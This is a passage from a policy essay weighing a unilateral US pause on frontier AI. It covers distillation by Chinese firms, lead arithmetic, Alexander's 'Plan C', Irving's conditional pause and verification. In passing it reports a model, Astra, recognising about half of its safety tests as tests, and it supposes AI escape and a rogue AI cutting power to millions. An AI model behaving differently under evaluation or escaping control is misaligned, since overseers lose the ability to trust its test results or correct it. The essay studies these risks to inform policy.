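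mtslive points out that people who warn about distillation often also warn that China would overtake the United States if it slowed, and that these two claims are hard to reconcile. A company that depends on its rival's models can follow closely without being able to take the lead.

It is unclear how much Chinese companies depend on American models. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official may have wanted to justify tougher controls, and the other two sources may have wanted to defend the developers' reputation.

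Chinese companies have pioneered several techniques that American companies now use in the basic design of their models, and they stay within months of the frontier with much less computing power. mtslive admits that its own argument is speculative and suggests measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models.

If a fraction d of Chinese progress depends on new American work, Chinese companies will advance at 1 − d of their usual pace once that work stops, and their lag will grow to its old length divided by 1 − d. A six-month lag would become nine months if d is a third, and 12 months if d is a half.

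In the example with B at 6, lengthening the lag from six months to nine raises the harm avoided from 6.5 units to 10.25, and lengthening it to 12 months raises it to 14. A 12-month lag would also make the pause worthwhile for someone who puts B at 15, because the result would be 5 units instead of the −2.5 from a six-month lag.

That is probably too generous, because American models already on sale would stay available for copying during a pause. Chinese companies could use them to close most of the remaining gap at nearly their usual speed, and would slow down only when they needed to go beyond those models. Dependence on American models would then delay ordinary fraud and hacking less than the calculation implies and do more to prevent China from getting far ahead, lowering B more than r.

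A slowdown would use up less of the lead than a halt. The table shows how a year of either would change a six-month American lead, measured in months of normal progress. It assumes that Chinese companies depend on American work for either none or half of their progress.

| What American companies do for a year | Chinese progress independent | Half of Chinese progress dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
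| Slow to half pace | Level | 3 months ahead |
| Stop | 6 months behind | Level |

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, which fits the middle column. If he is right about distillation, the right-hand column is closer to the truth, and democracies can slow down for longer than his limit allows. That supports his claim that slowing "somewhat" gives up little, but it doesn't make a long halt safe.

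mtslive also notes that American companies could slow the release of new abilities to the public without slowing their internal work as much. Chinese companies would have less to copy and the United States would keep its lead. That would not protect the companies' own staff, though, or prevent an escape or a theft.

Computing power could matter more than copying. Anthropic argues that past American success has given democracies a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task now is to avoid helping China catch up. Bauschard reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions vary. A pause in training would leave those data centres in place, so American companies could resume with more computers than their rivals. The Sanders bill would also stop new data centres from being built, and a long ban could lose an advantage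 that takes years to rebuild. But the bill's export ban would keep American equipment from Chinese companies, which might slow them more than having nothing new to copy.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that a pause by the United States would slow the whole world. That would make Americans safer only if Chinese companies depended heavily on American models, research or chips and could not replace them during the pause. If they needed American chips but not American models, the pause would have to cover chips as well. PauseAI US does not campaign for the United States to pause alone, though Elmore is more sympathetic to the idea than many others who worry about AI.

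### The argument over "Against SURA"

The researcher Carl Shulman, one of the people she disagrees with, thinks a unilateral pause would increase the risk. He argues that a pause will be far more useful later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and that pausing early may waste the opportunity.

Scott Alexander made a similar argument in his autumn 2026 essay "Against SURA". He uses SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop, their worried employees should resign, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI, whatever anyone else does.

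Alexander would prefer a global pause. He supports Plan A, a proposal by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, whose central element is a joint regime with China to regulate AI, as he explains in *Introducing Plan A*. But he doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback that he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

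1. Careful companies race ahead and widen their lead over careless ones.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They devote themselves to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Plan C is to race first and carry out a surgical pause later. Pausing now would undermine the plan by using up the lead needed for the later pause. If the United States has a six-month lead and pauses for six months while China keeps its usual pace, no lead remains. If half of Chinese progress depends on American work, China would make only three months' progress in that time, leaving the United States with a three-month lead.

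For Plan C to make Americans safer, the leaders would have to recognise the critical moment, stop then, prevent theft of the model and finish the safety work in the time available. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks it is wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander is more hopeful. He thinks a really good version of the fallback would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and he puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 25 per cent.

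The companies' behaviour so far gives mixed evidence about the second condition. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for several weeks. But Rodriguez reports that the company released its model Astra after testers told it they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because Astra recognised around half of the tests as tests. If companies find it hard to hold back a product in 2026, they would find it harder when the product is worth far more and a rival is three months behind.

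Buterin objects to the whole approach. He thinks Plan C's supporters mean well, but that the plan amounts to the cruder American view that the good side must win the race. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A Chinese company that considers itself careful could also adopt Plan C, and then both would race. But his objection supports a pause on safety grounds only if American restraint changes what others do. If China raced at the same speed either way, pausing would be better behaviour but might not make Americans any safer.

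The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that monitoring and delays cost money, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, the others would catch up and all of them would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a pause now would use up the lead while there is little catastrophic risk to avoid. Christiano's higher estimate of the danger over the same three years counts against this argument. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, but he says his views are independent.

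Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but disagrees about what damages it. He thinks resignations and public warnings clearly work, and that moderate forms of stopping probably help both the fallback and the global plan, even if everybody stopping at once would ruin the fallback. He also thinks people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. On his view, a pause would make Americans safer only if the benefit of the warning it sends outweighed the harm from the lost months.

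How much a pause by the United States alone must raise the chance of a global pause to be worthwhile depends on how likely Americans are to come through safely without a global one. Suppose that their chance is 95 per cent with a global pause and 75 per cent without one, and that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Their overall chance is then 77 per cent. If stopping alone cuts the 75 per cent to 70, it must raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 28 per cent to keep the overall chance the same. If the chance without a global pause is only 40 per cent, and stopping alone cuts it to 35, the chance of a global pause has to rise only from 10 to 17.5 per cent. Unsurprisingly, then, people who expect alignment to fail are keener on stopping at once, even when they agree with Alexander about everything else.

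### Stopping for a few months and then deciding

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the proposal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and refine the definition later with other companies and countries. It would keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. The company would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

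Anthropic's delay in November had some of these features, but the company did not make its restart depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI has adopted something like the reverse of Irving's condition. In 2025, as Rodriguez notes, it allowed itself to loosen its safeguards if a rival launched a dangerous model without similar protection.

A short pause avoids most of what worries Alexander and Amodei because it ends before the follower catches up. The same example shows this for a country six months behind, if all the harms build up evenly over the year.

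| Length of pause | Harm avoided if B is 6 a year | Harm avoided if B is 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 6.5 | −2.5 |

With the higher B, the best length for the pause is about four months. After that, each month does Americans more harm, through lost defences and bargaining power, than it prevents, because Chinese models are by then causing too much of the harm that the pause would otherwise have avoided. The calculation slightly understates the value of short pauses, since China can't gain much power over Americans while it is still behind.

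If the United States pauses for three months and nobody joins, it will have half its lead left if China keeps its usual pace. That would leave less time for a pause at the critical moment, when Alexander and Shulman think a pause would do the most good. Irving's answer is that Americans will have lost nothing if the staff who moved to alignment learn enough in those three months to need three fewer months later.

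The condition also has to be believable. Irving rejects the idea that a conditional pause is simply easier for companies to accept than an unconditional one. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals were responding, which they rarely do. A rival might announce a pause but continue its experiments, or slow down for unrelated reasons. Managers who had lost customers would be tempted to decide that no rival had paused, while those who had staked their reputation on the pause might be too quick to believe that rivals had joined it.

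Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore made a related complaint about Anthropic's call for a global pause in June. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn objects that the company never specified what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume. Irving's condition gives a reason to end a pause if the others don't follow, but if they do, somebody still has to decide when it is safe to resume.

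If the United States paused, Washington would need to know what Chinese companies were doing. It could easily detect an open refusal to pause, because better Chinese models would keep appearing and the developers would probably publish the weights. Secret cheating after a promise to stop would be much harder to detect. The Anthropic report that Hahn discusses warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead".

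Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. He also calls a treaty a non-starter, because the Senate would have to ratify it (Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). He expects the two presidents to negotiate only after a rogue AI has killed people, perhaps by cutting off power to tens of millions for a month. A conditional pause might then be the quickest first move, since the United States could stop before the terms were settled and resume if China did not stop too. The pause would protect Americans for more than a few months only if China joined and inspectors could confirm that it had, so the verification equipment would need to be ready before the accident.
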